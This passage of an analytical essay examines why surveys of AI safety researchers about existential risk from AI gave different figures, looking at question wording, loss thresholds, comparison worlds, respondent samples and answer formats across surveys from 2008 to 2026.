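| Probability of losing more than 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Probability of losing more than 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of losing more than 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of losing more than 99% | 0% | 10% |
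| Expected fraction of value lost | 19.6% | 23% |

The last row for A is 20% of 98%. For B it is 10% + 6% + 6% + 1%, and more than half of that total comes from outcomes in which the future keeps some of its value.

Which researcher looks more worried depends on the threshold in the question. At 10%, B's answer is two and a half times A's, and at 90% it is half of A's. At 50% they give the same answer, so a survey that used only that threshold would make them appear to agree, even though A expects either near-total loss or none and B is certain that some value will be lost. B also expects to lose slightly more on average, despite giving near-total loss half the probability that A does.

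Bensinger defended his wording mainly by arguing that the threshold seldom matters. He said he had left "drastically" vague so that people wouldn't get hung up on it, since many AI catastrophes would be extreme enough to make the exact figure irrelevant. If AI failure almost always means losing 98% or more of the future's value, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. He is right about researcher A, for whom any threshold from 1% to 90% gives the same answer because no possible loss falls between those figures.

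The defence fails for researcher B. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% lowers B's answer from 20% to 10%, because the 60% loss no longer counts. B's answer changes by a factor of five between Bensinger's threshold of 10% and the 90% that Aird thought more usual, with no change needed in B's beliefs.

Aird made a claim similar to Bensinger's in a separate discussion, doubting that people's estimates would change much if the threshold were 99% instead of 75%. In the example, B's answer is 10% at either threshold. A's drops from 20% to zero, but mainly because A's loss is set at exactly 98%. A real person with views like A's would expect a range of losses near the top of the scale, so their answer would fall less sharply. Even so, when people expect near-total losses, the choice of threshold is irrelevant only if it stays below those losses.

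The respondent who answered 98% and 96% was close to A. They expected extinction or something nearly as bad, and even in the hopeful exception they described, almost everything was lost, so partial losses don't explain why those answers were so high. But the respondent who answered 20% to both questions said the number depended on whether great futures could count as losses, so the threshold or something like it did matter for that person. One forum reader who had forecast the results sided with Bensinger in practice. They noticed the ambiguity but decided that their forecast would be the same whether people took "drastically less" to mean 5% less or 90% less.

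Bensinger's defence also addresses only how much value is at stake when AI fails. Two of the respondents had widened what counts as a failure to include a world in which AI moulds people's preferences and satisfies them, and a world in which nobody builds advanced AI. Someone could agree that a violent takeover would destroy 98% of the future's value and still be unsure whether to count worlds like these as failures.

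### Three ways to ask more precisely

Zhang suggested putting a percentage in the question, and Bensinger agreed that he would probably do so if he wrote it again. This would stop respondents from unknowingly using different thresholds. The result would still depend on the percentage chosen, and a single threshold can hide a large disagreement, as the example of the invented researchers shows.

Another suggestion in the forum discussion was to ask about some of the thresholds 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The person who suggested this thought most safety researchers might give nearly the same answer each time, or very different ones, and that the survey would be worth running to find out. But people who see several thresholds together may adjust their answers to fit one another. Showing each person only one threshold would avoid this, but dividing 44 respondents among five thresholds would leave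 groups of about nine. When answers range from 2% to 98%, chance alone could produce large differences between groups that small.

Zhang also proposed asking directly for the expected fraction of value lost. This question needs no threshold and would suit people who want to compare the benefits of different kinds of work. Bensinger acknowledged that a number would have made such calculations easier. The answers he collected allow only very loose estimates. For example, the table shows how low and how high the expected loss could be for someone who gives a 20% probability, assuming no future is worse than extinction.

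| Threshold they had in mind | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 28% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 18% | 92% |

The lowest figures are for the case where every drastic loss barely exceeds the threshold and nothing is lost otherwise. The highest are for the case where every drastic loss is total and every other future loses as much as it can without crossing the threshold. If a person answers p and the threshold is t, their expected loss is between p × t and p + (1 − p) × t. Real beliefs are unlikely to be at either extreme, but we can't tell from an answer of 20% where between them a person's beliefs lie.

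Asking for the expected loss would hide other differences between respondents. An answer of 20% could come from someone who sees a one-in-five chance of extinction and otherwise no loss, or from someone who is certain that humanity will survive but lose a fifth of the possible value. These two people might want very different policies. The answer would also be more sensitive to futures worse than extinction. If one such future has a 1% probability and an L of 1,000%, meaning that it is ten times as far below the comparison world as extinction is, it adds 10 percentage points to the expected loss but at most one point to the probability of exceeding any threshold.

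Answers at enough thresholds would also give the expected loss. If L is always between 0% and 100%, E[L] is the average of P(L > t) over all t in that range. Researcher B's answer is 100% for thresholds below 2%, 50% from 2% to 20%, 20% from 20% to 60%, and 10% above 60%. Weighting each answer by the width of its range gives 2% + 9% + 8% + 4%, which is 23% again. The answers can't be recovered from the expected loss, because many different sets of beliefs have an expected loss of 23%.

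## Less than it could have been compared with what, and through whose failure?

Respondents had to choose another future to compare with the one they expected, and their answers could depend on that choice. They also had to decide which losses to attribute to the cause named in each question, which was too little technical safety research in Q1 and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in Q2. Most of the comments Bensinger printed in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* concern one of these choices, and some respondents reported how much their numbers depended on them.

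### The world with enough research

For Q1, the comparison world was the one in Note B, with ten thousand emulated researchers and 200 subjective years of work. Bensinger asked respondents to suppose that the emulation technology somehow changed nothing else.

Bensinger ruled out the perfect program as a comparison, which would have set a higher standard. Suppose the perfect program would lead to a future worth 100 units, the research effort to one worth 60, and our own history to one worth 50. We would have lost half the value compared with the perfect program, but only a sixth compared with the research effort. Bensinger accepted that some respondents might expect so much research to do as well in practice as the perfect program, in which case the choice of standard would make no difference to their answers.

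This comparison makes Q1 a poor measure of how worried someone is. Respondents should give a higher answer if they expect our future to go badly, but also if they have more faith in research. Someone certain that misaligned AI would destroy everything and that no amount of research could prevent it should answer 0% to Q1 and 100% to Q2.

Note B also affected which losses seemed to result from too little research. The forum reader who forecast a mean of 14% for Q1 first gave 2.5% as his own answer, counting only futures in which a lack of the right research was the key reason for the loss. He raised it to 4% after reading Note B. He thought that so many researchers with so much time would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would turn to moral philosophy, political science and AI governance. He also expected that if someone told them to stick to technical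 work, they would find ways to make the rest look technical.

One respondent, who answered 10% to Q1 and 5% to Q2, reasoned similarly. They thought a massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination, even using only technical means. Their examples included nuclear war, climate change, authoritarianism and a "production web", an economy of automated companies that people can no longer steer. They didn't know what probability to give all of this, and felt their answer to Q2 had a firmer basis.

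Others were unsure how broad the research was meant to be. A respondent who answered 60% and 80% said their 60% might go up if "technical" research included philosophy (such as ethics and decision theory) and social sciences (such as economics). Note A didn't settle this, because it defined the research by its aim of making highly capable AI reliably beneficial, which a philosopher could share. The respondent who answered 20% to both questions was similarly unsure whether such a world would also do more work on governance.

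A respondent who answered 25% and 30% reasoned that a world that pauses everything for a huge safety project must also be willing to give up some speed and competitiveness in its AI systems, and that this willingness could remove the vast majority of the risk. Bensinger had asked people to hold everything else fixed, but it's hard to picture the effort without that willingness. Another respondent, who answered 50% and 70%, had imagined alignment research going "much better" than it does now, rather than an ideal effort. If more research can only prevent more losses, they would have answered at least 50% to Q1 had they imagined the full effort in Note B.

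### Would anyone use the results?

Research prevents a disaster only if the people building AI apply it. Respondents disagreed about whether failing to apply it counted as not doing enough research.

A respondent from OpenAI, who answered 15% to Q1 and 30% to Q2, described two versions of the comparison world. In the first, the ten thousand researchers spend the 200 years building the first AGI themselves, thinking carefully about safety as they go. In the second, they give a blueprint to whoever is building AGI, who may or may not follow it. The respondent answered for the second version. They were much more optimistic about the first, and said their Q1 answer for it would have been about the same as their Q2 answer, roughly double what they gave.

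One respondent, who answered 68% to Q1 and 63% to Q2, called Q1 ambiguous but decided from the notes that it included cases where some people do enough safety research and others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. Including these cases raised their Q1 answer. Another respondent, who answered 10% and 12%, gave Q2 the higher number because the builders of AGI might ignore what the research told them to do. Both respondents expected the same kind of failure, but only the first counted it under Q1.

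### What did the deployers want?

Q2 depends on what the people deploying AI systems "wanted/intended". A respondent who answered 80% to Q1 and 70% to Q2 thought it mattered a lot whether this meant their present values or the values they would hold after some process of reflection. Suppose an AI system gives its deployers exactly what they ask for, and this closes off a future they would have preferred after more thought. The loss counts toward Q2 if the question means their reflective values, but not if it means their present values, since the system did what they wanted at the time. The respondent didn't say which reading they had assumed, or how much their number would have changed under the other reading.

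Even when deployers' intentions are clear, they may be bad. A respondent from FHI, who answered 48% to Q1 and 56% to Q2, pointed out that those intentions could conflict with the overall value of the future, which might then benefit if AI systems did something else. This respondent had assumed that Bensinger meant AI systems doing things that are systematically bad for the future, which is very different from what the question literally asked. Their answer to the literal Q2 was more like 38%.

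So about a third of this person's original figure depended on how they read the question. An AI system that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders can count toward Q2 on the broad reading, but not on the literal one. The change also moves their Q2 answer from above their Q1 answer of 48% to below it, at 38%. If both figures are right, they saw at least a 10% chance of a loss that research could have prevented but that did not come from AI systems defying their deployers.

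Note B described a comparison world only for Q1. The respondent who answered 60% and 80% asked which worlds Q2 compared. They chose to compare the default course of events with a world in which AI systems "somehow manage to" do what their deployers wanted. The other possibility they raised involved a world that makes a serious effort to solve alignment.

A world of obedient AI might not be good. Someone who expects a dictator to control the AI might think the future would be nearly worthless whether or not the AI was obedient, so a takeover by misaligned AI would lose little. Pessimism about people therefore lowers the answer to Q2 when the comparison is with a world of obedient AI. A world that had worked hard on alignment might also have taken more care over who controlled the AI, and comparing the future with that world would set a higher standard.

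### Why Q2 usually got the higher number

The mean for Q2 was 10 points above the mean for Q1, but most respondents gave similar answers to both questions. Of the 43 who gave single figures, 25 gave two answers within five points of each other. One person who answered 10% twice said they hadn't thought too hard about the difference between the questions. Fourteen people answered at least 15 points higher on Q2 than on Q1, and they account for about 90% of the difference between the means.

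Some of the explanations can be quantified. If every loss that counts under Q1 also counts under Q2, the answer to Q1 divided by the answer to Q2 is the chance that the research effort would have prevented a loss caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

| Q1 | Q2 | Q1 ÷ Q2 | The respondent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 83% | A world willing to make the effort would avoid most of the risk |
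| 10% | 12% | 83% | Builders of AGI might not follow the research |
| 15% | 30% | 50% | Researchers would only hand over a blueprint |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | Work on deployment is important and isn't technical research |
| 26% | 66% | 39% | A solution might go unused, cost too much or not exist |
| 20% | 90% | 22% | Technical research is necessary but far from sufficient |

The MIRI respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive AI system might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make systems less capable, so competition would push developers to do without it. Or alignment might be impossible. Extra research in the comparison world would not remove any of these dangers, though better governance might help with the first two.

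The largest gap, 70 points, came from a respondent who thought humanity needed a massive effort on technical research and a major effort on a much wider range of things. Their answer to Q1 matched the survey median, but their answer to Q2 was three times the median, so the Q1 figure alone would not have shown how pessimistic they were.

Bensinger printed comments from all five people who gave Q1 the higher number. As noted earlier, one expected research to fix coordination, and another counted failures to apply that research. A third answered 73% and 70% because they gave some weight to existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but aren't about alignment. The fourth, who answered 98% and 96%, allowed for people deliberately salvaging a little value, and the fifth asked whether present or reflective values counted. For at least four of the five, Q1 included something that Q2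 left out, so the division in the table would not fit their answers.

### Can either figure stand for the total risk from AI?

A reader of the survey results on LessWrong suspected that some of the highest answers came from people who had misread the questions. They might have estimated how likely a loss was assuming that research fell short, or assuming that AI systems were misaligned. For example, someone who gives misalignment a 40% chance of happening, and a 75% chance of ruining the future if it does, should answer 30% to Q2, but would answer 75% if they took misalignment for granted. Another reader replied that at least one person in the field did hold probabilities that high, but didn't know whether that person had taken part.

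The comments give some evidence that respondents did not widely misread the question as assuming misalignment. The MIRI respondent's three reasons for answering 66% are all ways misalignment could come about, which would have been irrelevant if they had assumed it from the start. Another respondent, who answered 1.9% and 2%, put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%. If AGI were certain, their answer to Q2 would rise only to about 2.1%, so their low answers reflected confidence that AGI would go well.

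Even when respondents understood the questions as intended, each question covers only some of the ways AI could cost us a good future.

| How the loss comes about | Q1 | Q2, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over, and more research would have stopped them | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over because their builders ignored the research | Disputed | Yes |
| AI systems take over, and no research could have stopped them | No | Yes |
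| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule permanently | Only if research would have prevented it | No |
| A war fought with obedient AI weapons destroys civilisation | Only if research would have prevented it | No |

Q2 is a better figure for the total than Q1. Q1 leaves out disasters that research could not prevent, and the respondent who listed nuclear war and climate change may have counted disasters that AI did not cause. Read literally, Q2 gives a minimum for the total, because it covers only losses that involve AI.

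How much Q2 leaves out depends on how likely people think the other routes are. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several explanations. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios involving misaligned AI. The alternatives were intentional misuse, a war between humans that would not have happened without developments in AI, and "other scenarios". This last option had a median of 20%, the highest of any single option. Some of those other scenarios may also have involved misalignment, so the total for misalignment could be above half.

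If Bensinger's respondents divided the risk in the same way, someone who answered 30% to Q2 would put the total at 60%. But the thirteen people who answered more than 50% can't have divided it that way, because doubling their answers gives a probability above 100%. They must have either attributed more than half of the risk to misalignment or counted other things under Q2, as the respondent who answered 56% did.

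Adding the answers to Q1 and Q2 doesn't give the total either, because many losses count under both. Two respondents each answered 20% to Q1 and 40% to Q2. Their probability of a loss with at least one of the named causes could be from 40%, if Q2 covers everything in Q1, to 60%, if the questions don't overlap. Their answers don't include misuse or war that research could not have prevented.

Rohin Shah, who had commented on the phrasing before the survey went out, kept both causes when he summarised the results in his newsletter on AI alignment. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, told readers not to link to the survey with the claim that "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". He objected that the numbers were not robust and that selection had affected who answered. Another reason not to make that claim is that Q2 names a specific cause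 and so leaves out misuse and war, which means 30% may be lower than the participants' estimate of the total risk from AI. It may still be too high for the field as a whole if the more worried researchers were more likely to reply.

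## Why did a survey that asked about "existential catastrophe" get lower figures?

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a similar group for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, whatever the cause. Their question covered more of the total risk than Bensinger's did, but the answers were much lower.

### What the 2020 survey asked

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers to take an online survey, and 75 of them (56%) did. They wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. They gave respondents Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, then explained that a catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They listed three kinds of case:

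- AI directly causes the catastrophe.
- AI contributes to the catastrophe, which would not have happened without it.
- Humanity survives, but makes such poor use of AI that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

So anyone who read the definition knew that an outcome could count as a catastrophe even if humanity survived. This is close to what Bensinger meant by a future worth "drastically less than it could have been".

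The abbreviated report that Clarke and colleagues published in June 2021 covers what respondents thought would be to blame if a catastrophe happened, but not how likely they thought one was. One co-author had given the overall probabilities in a forum comment a few days earlier, when readers of Bensinger's results were trying to work out why his figures were so high. Clarke and colleagues offered the full results only on request, so readers can't recalculate the averages from individual answers as they can for Bensinger's survey.

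| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 23% | 10% |
| 2020: the same, within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| 2020: the same, at any time, with no further longtermist work on AI | 32% | 25% |
| 2021: Q1 (too little technical safety research) | 30% | 20% |
| 2021: Q2 (AI systems not doing what deployers intended) | 40% | 30% |

For the third row, respondents imagined that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) or the related "rationality" community would stop working on or funding AI safety and governance. Those figures are the closest to Q2's, but Bensinger didn't ask anyone to suppose that this would happen, and none of the comments he printed suggests that anyone did.

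A time limit doesn't explain the gap either, because the main 2020 question covered catastrophes "at any point in time" and Bensinger didn't set a deadline. The median estimate for a catastrophe within 50 years was 5%, which happens to match Carlsmith's figure for one by 2070, although his covered only misaligned, power-seeking AI.

### Why the 2020 figures should have been higher

The author who posted the results wrote that the two surveys described the outcome similarly enough that the difference would not affect his own estimate. The 2020 question also included misuse and war, which Q2 leaves out when read literally, so he thought the 2020 figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. Bensinger was also struck by this.

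Sam Clarke, one of the three people who ran the 2020 survey, had also forecast Bensinger's results. He expected a median of 5% for each question, half the 2020 median. The actual medians were 20% and 30%.

The gap may be roughly twice as large when both figures cover the same causes. The median respondent in 2020 attributed half of the risk to three scenarios involving misaligned AI. Half of the 10% median is 5%, and the median for Q2 was 30%, so the medians may differ by a factor of six instead of three. The true factor could well be smaller, because multiplying two medians is not strictly valid and misalignment's share may have been above half.

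It is also somewhat unclear which catastrophes the 2020 respondents counted. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the definition technically covers disasters in which AI plays no part. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year permanently ruins humanity's prospects. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, the catastrophe counts as "due to AI", because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

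The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them, but the authors guessed that most participants hadn't thought of the issue. Another reader objected that the question combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, which call for very different action. The authors replied that humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that they had wanted to know what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

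Counting these disasters would have raised the 2020 answers, so removing them could only widen the gap. Q2 had a similar loophole, and one respondent who counted futures in which nobody builds advanced AI answered 50% instead of 15%. If many more people used the loophole in 2021 than in 2020, that would explain part of the difference, but only one of Bensinger's respondents mentioned using it.

### How much does the sample explain?

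The most obvious difference between the samples is the number of people from MIRI, who were by far the most pessimistic group in 2021. Of the respondents who named an affiliation, 5 of 27 (19%) named MIRI in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 (2%) in 2020. The table shows how the answers to Q2 change when different respondents are left out.

| Respondents counted | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
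| 2021: everyone who gave a single figure | 43 | 40% | 30% |
| 2021: without the people who named MIRI | 38 | 35% | 30% |
| 2021: only people who named another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| 2021: an extreme guess about hidden MIRI staff | 26 | 25% | 16.5% |
| 2020: existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 23% | 10% |

Leaving the five people who named MIRI out of the 2021 results reduces the 17-point gap between the means by about 5 points, but doesn't change the 20-point gap between the medians. Also leaving out everyone who named no affiliation reduces the gap between the means by about 12 points in total. That comparison is uneven, because the 2020 mean still includes the 32 people who named no affiliation in that survey. Even with both groups left out, the 2021 median drops only to 26%, more than two and a half times the 2020 median.

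Some MIRI staff may have replied without naming MIRI. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, 17 of the roughly 117 recipients worked there. The extreme guess is that all 17 replied, and that the 12 who didn't say where they worked gave the 12 highest answers among people with no stated affiliation. This is very unlikely, because only about 38% of all recipients replied. Without those 17 people, the mean would be 25%, almost the same as in 2020, but the median would still be 16.5%.

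MIRI respondents can therefore account for much of the difference between the means, and conceivably nearly all of it. They can't explain why the typical respondent gave a higher number in 2021. At least half of the 2020 respondents answered 10% or less, but only 9 of the 43 who answered Q2 in 2021 did.

The recipients also differed, although both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger added DeepMind, OpenAI and people who had recently left OpenAI. Clarke and colleagues added at least eight other organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Partnership on AI, as well as some independent researchers.

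Including OpenAI did not push Bensinger's figures up, since the respondents who named it averaged only 21% on Q2. The 16 people who named FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy averaged 30%, with a median of 25%. If the choice of organisations explains the gap, people at the organisations that only Clarke and colleagues contacted must have been much less worried. For example, if half of the 2020 answers came from organisations that both surveys contacted and averaged 30%, the other half must have averaged 16%.

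Bensinger guessed that the 2020 survey reached more people who had carefully worked out a prediction about AI but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity, while his own reached more people who worked on AI alignment but had spent little time on forecasting. Nobody outside the survey team can check this without the 2020 answers for each organisation.

However, one forecast suggests that the high answers in 2021 weren't confined to a few places. Before seeing the results, a forum reader predicted the mean answer to Q2 at each organisation. The actual mean was higher than the prediction at all five organisations that respondents named:

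| Organisation | Forecast | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% | 21% |
| FHI | 11% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 8% | 35% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 60% | 80% |

The groups are tiny, with only two people from CHAI or UC Berkeley, and this was one reader's forecast. Still, the result fits a cause that affected everyone's answers better than it fits a few extra pessimists from MIRI.

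### Chance, silence and the length of the form

The researcher who posted the 2020 survey's results listed random noise among his explanations. The answers to Q2 have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of about 29 points, so the mean of 43 answers would typically be off by about 4.5 points because of chance in who replied. If the 2020 answers were as widely spread, chance would typically produce a difference of 5 or 6 points between the two means. The actual difference is about three times that. Treating the respondents as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 50% for the Q2 median, which does not include 10%. Chance probably contributed to the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

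These calculations assume that the people who replied had similar views to those who didn't. For non-response alone to explain the gap in the means, Bensinger's roughly 117 recipients would have had to average 23% overall. The 73 who did not reply would then have averaged about 13%, a third of the average among those who did. The difference could be that large if people who saw little danger also saw little reason to answer, but the same might be true of the 60 people who did not respond to the 2020 survey.

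Bensinger suggested that his survey, which was much shorter, might have attracted people who were busier, lazier or less interested in the subject. But the longer survey had the higher response rate, 56% against 38%, so its length can't have put many people off. It is also unclear why busy or uninterested people would give higher probabilities. If anything, one might expect people with little interest in AI risk to think it was low.

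Researchers may have become more worried in the nine months between the surveys. The only direct evidence on this is a comment from a respondent at OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that their estimates had not changed significantly in about two years.

### Did Bensinger's own views affect the answers?

The researcher who posted the 2020 survey's results agreed with Bensinger that respondents' wish to please him, or the influence of the forum dispute, probably explained part of the difference. At least some respondents gave Bensinger their names, since he removed names from the spreadsheet before publishing it. They might have been reluctant to tell a colleague at MIRI that there was little to worry about.

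The forum dispute is a less convincing explanation, because most of the numbers in it were low. Someone who anchored on Carlsmith's 5% or 80,000 Hours' range of 1% to 10% would have given a lower answer. Bensinger's prediction that most researchers would go above 10% could have raised answers, but only to somewhere above 10%, and the median for Q2 was 30%.

Social pressure may have lowered some answers in 2020. One participant later recalled feeling uneasy about giving a 65% probability to outcomes when he expected many respected people to say 10%. He worried about making himself or the community look weird. He gave his real estimates anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous, but others with similar worries might have lowered theirs. If so, some of the gap comes from answers that were too low in 2020 rather than too high in 2021.

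Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates, doubted that embarrassment was the main reason. Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates Aird had collected. People might well give lower numbers in public, but Aird noted that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. He suspected that something about Bensinger's survey had either attracted people with high estimates or encouraged high answers. He couldn't say what it was, and wouldn't have expected Bensinger's name to have such a large effect.

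### Fourteen options below 10%

Bensinger let respondents type any probability, while Clarke and colleagues asked theirs to choose the closest figure from a list of 33, which ran from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger thought so many fine distinctions at the low end would make low answers seem normal. The low numbers also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but he doubted that the order mattered much.

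The 2020 list of options allowed people to give high answers. Rounding each of Bensinger's Q2 answers to the nearest option on that list leaves the mean at 40% and the median at 30%. If the list lowered the answers, it must have influenced what people thought was a reasonable number.

People who aren't sure what to answer sometimes treat the middle of a list as the normal choice. The middle option in this survey, the seventeenth of 33, was 20%, which is lower than the 50% at the middle of an ordinary scale but twice the median answer. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so it seems no one chose any of the three lowest options.

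Answer formats can greatly change the public's risk estimates. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to an example from the institute's research, in which the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one version of a question and 1 in 15 million with another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, but the example probabilities also differed, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

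A member of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts because most of them already had well-thought-out views on the subject. A reader replied that this didn't settle how much smaller the effect would be. The public's two answers differ by a factor of almost a million, or nearly six orders of magnitude. The medians of the 2020 and 2021 surveys differ by a factor of three, or about half an order of magnitude. An effect on experts less than a tenth as large, measured in orders of magnitude, would be enough to produce the whole gap.

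Some specialists had settled views, such as the respondent from OpenAI who used estimates they had held for years. But several of Bensinger's respondents called their numbers made up or off the cuff. In 2020, the median respondent rated their confidence in their estimates of the different scenarios at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random. People this uncertain might well have been influenced by the list.

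Bensinger's open format may have had the opposite effect. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, describe asking people to produce their own number from 0% to 100% as the traditional method. One known problem is that people sometimes write 50% when they mean they have no idea. Five people answered 50% to Q2. If all five had chosen 10% from a list instead, the mean would have been 35% and the median 22%, so this could account for part of the gap. But four of the five also left comments about the substance of the question, which suggests that they weren't just saying they had no idea.

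The answer list is a more likely explanation for the medians than the number of MIRI staff, because it could have affected every respondent. But nobody showed the same specialists both formats, so its effect on them is unknown.

### "Catastrophe" and "drastically less"

The researcher who posted the 2020 survey's results also suggested that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, because people often skip the definitions in a survey. Some readers of the results made this mistake too. Alexander first described the 10% median correctly, as the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, but by the end of his post he was calling it the chance that unaligned AI "will result in human extinction".

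This mistake could explain the gap in the means only if a large share of respondents made it. Suppose that respondents who understood the definition gave an average of 40%, as in Bensinger's survey, and those who thought of extinction gave an average of 20%. About 85% of respondents would then have had to misread the question to bring the overall mean down to 23%. If those who thought of extinction gave an average of 10%, the share would be 57%.

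Other answers in the 2020 survey make a misreading on that scale unlikely. One scenario that Clarke and colleagues offered as an explanation for the catastrophe was that AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. Someone who thought that only extinction counted should have given this scenario a probability close to zero. The median estimate was at least 10%, so at least half of those who gave one took the scenario seriously. Some of them may still have misread the main question, and realized only when they read the scenario that humanity could survive an existential catastrophe.

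He also suggested that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the two phrases are meant to mean the same thing. A future can fall short without any sudden disaster, so someone answering quickly might think of more possibilities when reading Bensinger's question.

This effect should be weaker among people who read the 2020 definition, which explicitly included cases where humanity survives but falls short, and among people who noticed the title "Existential risk from AI" on Bensinger's form. The participant who had worried about looking weird in 2020 remembered the wording of the two surveys as quite similar. But he was recalling the questions months later, and people who find two phrases similar side by side can still respond differently to each one alone. Because the surveys also differed in their respondents,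 answer formats and organisers, we can't tell from their averages how much of the gap came from the wording.

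## What do AI safety specialists answer when asked about extinction or disempowerment?

Between 2008 and 2026, surveys of people who study the risks of human extinction or loss of control got medians from 5% to 80%. The highest came from a question that didn't mention the value of the future. The results don't follow the pattern we would expect if asking about value pushed answers up, which is that specialists would give lower numbers when a question only asks whether humanity will survive or stay in control.

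### Extinction from superintelligent AI, 2008

In July 2008, people attending the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about the rest of the century. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most disasters, participants estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. These are some of the medians:

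| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The median estimate for AI was the same for extinction as for a billion deaths. For war, the median was 30% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction, and for natural pandemics it was 5% and 0.05%. Participants seem to have thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone else too, although medians don't reveal individual answers. Bensinger relied on a similar assumption to defend his vague loss threshold.

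The AI question covered only deaths, so a takeover that left people alive would not have counted. Sandberg and Bostrom also invited participants to name other risks. Several named a totalitarian world government, so at least some of them were worried about futures that people would survive but not want.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. The participants were mainly academics who studied various global dangers, so many probably weren't AI specialists.

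Michael Aird compared the 2008 survey, among other earlier ones, with Bensinger's under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. But the 2008 question was much narrower than Bensinger's and nearly 13 years older, so its median of 5% is only weak evidence that the 2021 answers were odd.

### Conjecture's staff, 2023

Conjecture (2023), a London company that worked on AI alignment, surveyed its own staff and received 23 replies that April. Both questions were about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first covered only disasters that happened because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second also covered deliberate misuse and anything else AI might do.

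The medians were 70% for the first question and 80% for the second, and the means were 59% and 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. The means were lower than the medians because most people answered above 60% and a minority answered far below that. In 2020 and 2021, the means were higher than the medians.

These medians are more than double the 30% that Bensinger got for Q2, even though Conjecture's questions left out futures that lose most of their value under human control. In the 2021 survey, the five MIRI respondents came closest, with means of 70% and 80%. A LessWrong reader thought Conjecture's staff would have given answers like these almost regardless of how dangerous AI really was. As the reader remembered it, the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, put the chance of disaster at about 90%, and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The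 reader would have found similar numbers from AI staff at Facebook much more informative.

Adding misuse and other causes raised the mean by only 12 points, so on average Conjecture's staff attributed about five sixths of the risk to loss of control. The median respondent to the 2020 survey attributed only half to misaligned AI. Read literally, Q2 would therefore leave out little of the risk that Conjecture's staff estimated, but perhaps half of the risk that the 2020 respondents estimated.

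Conjecture didn't specify a time frame, and several respondents found it hard to answer without one. Maris Sala, who ran the survey, suspected that respondents were thinking of roughly this century. She also pointed out that they had taken into account the benefits of safety work, including Conjecture's own, and that their estimates would have been higher without it.

Conjecture called the results the probability of human extinction in the title and captions, although the question also covered disempowerment. The median of 70% therefore doesn't show how likely the staff thought extinction alone was.

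### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, and acknowledged that leaving out the others was a further source of bias. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of their report, and the organisers said they checked every claim.

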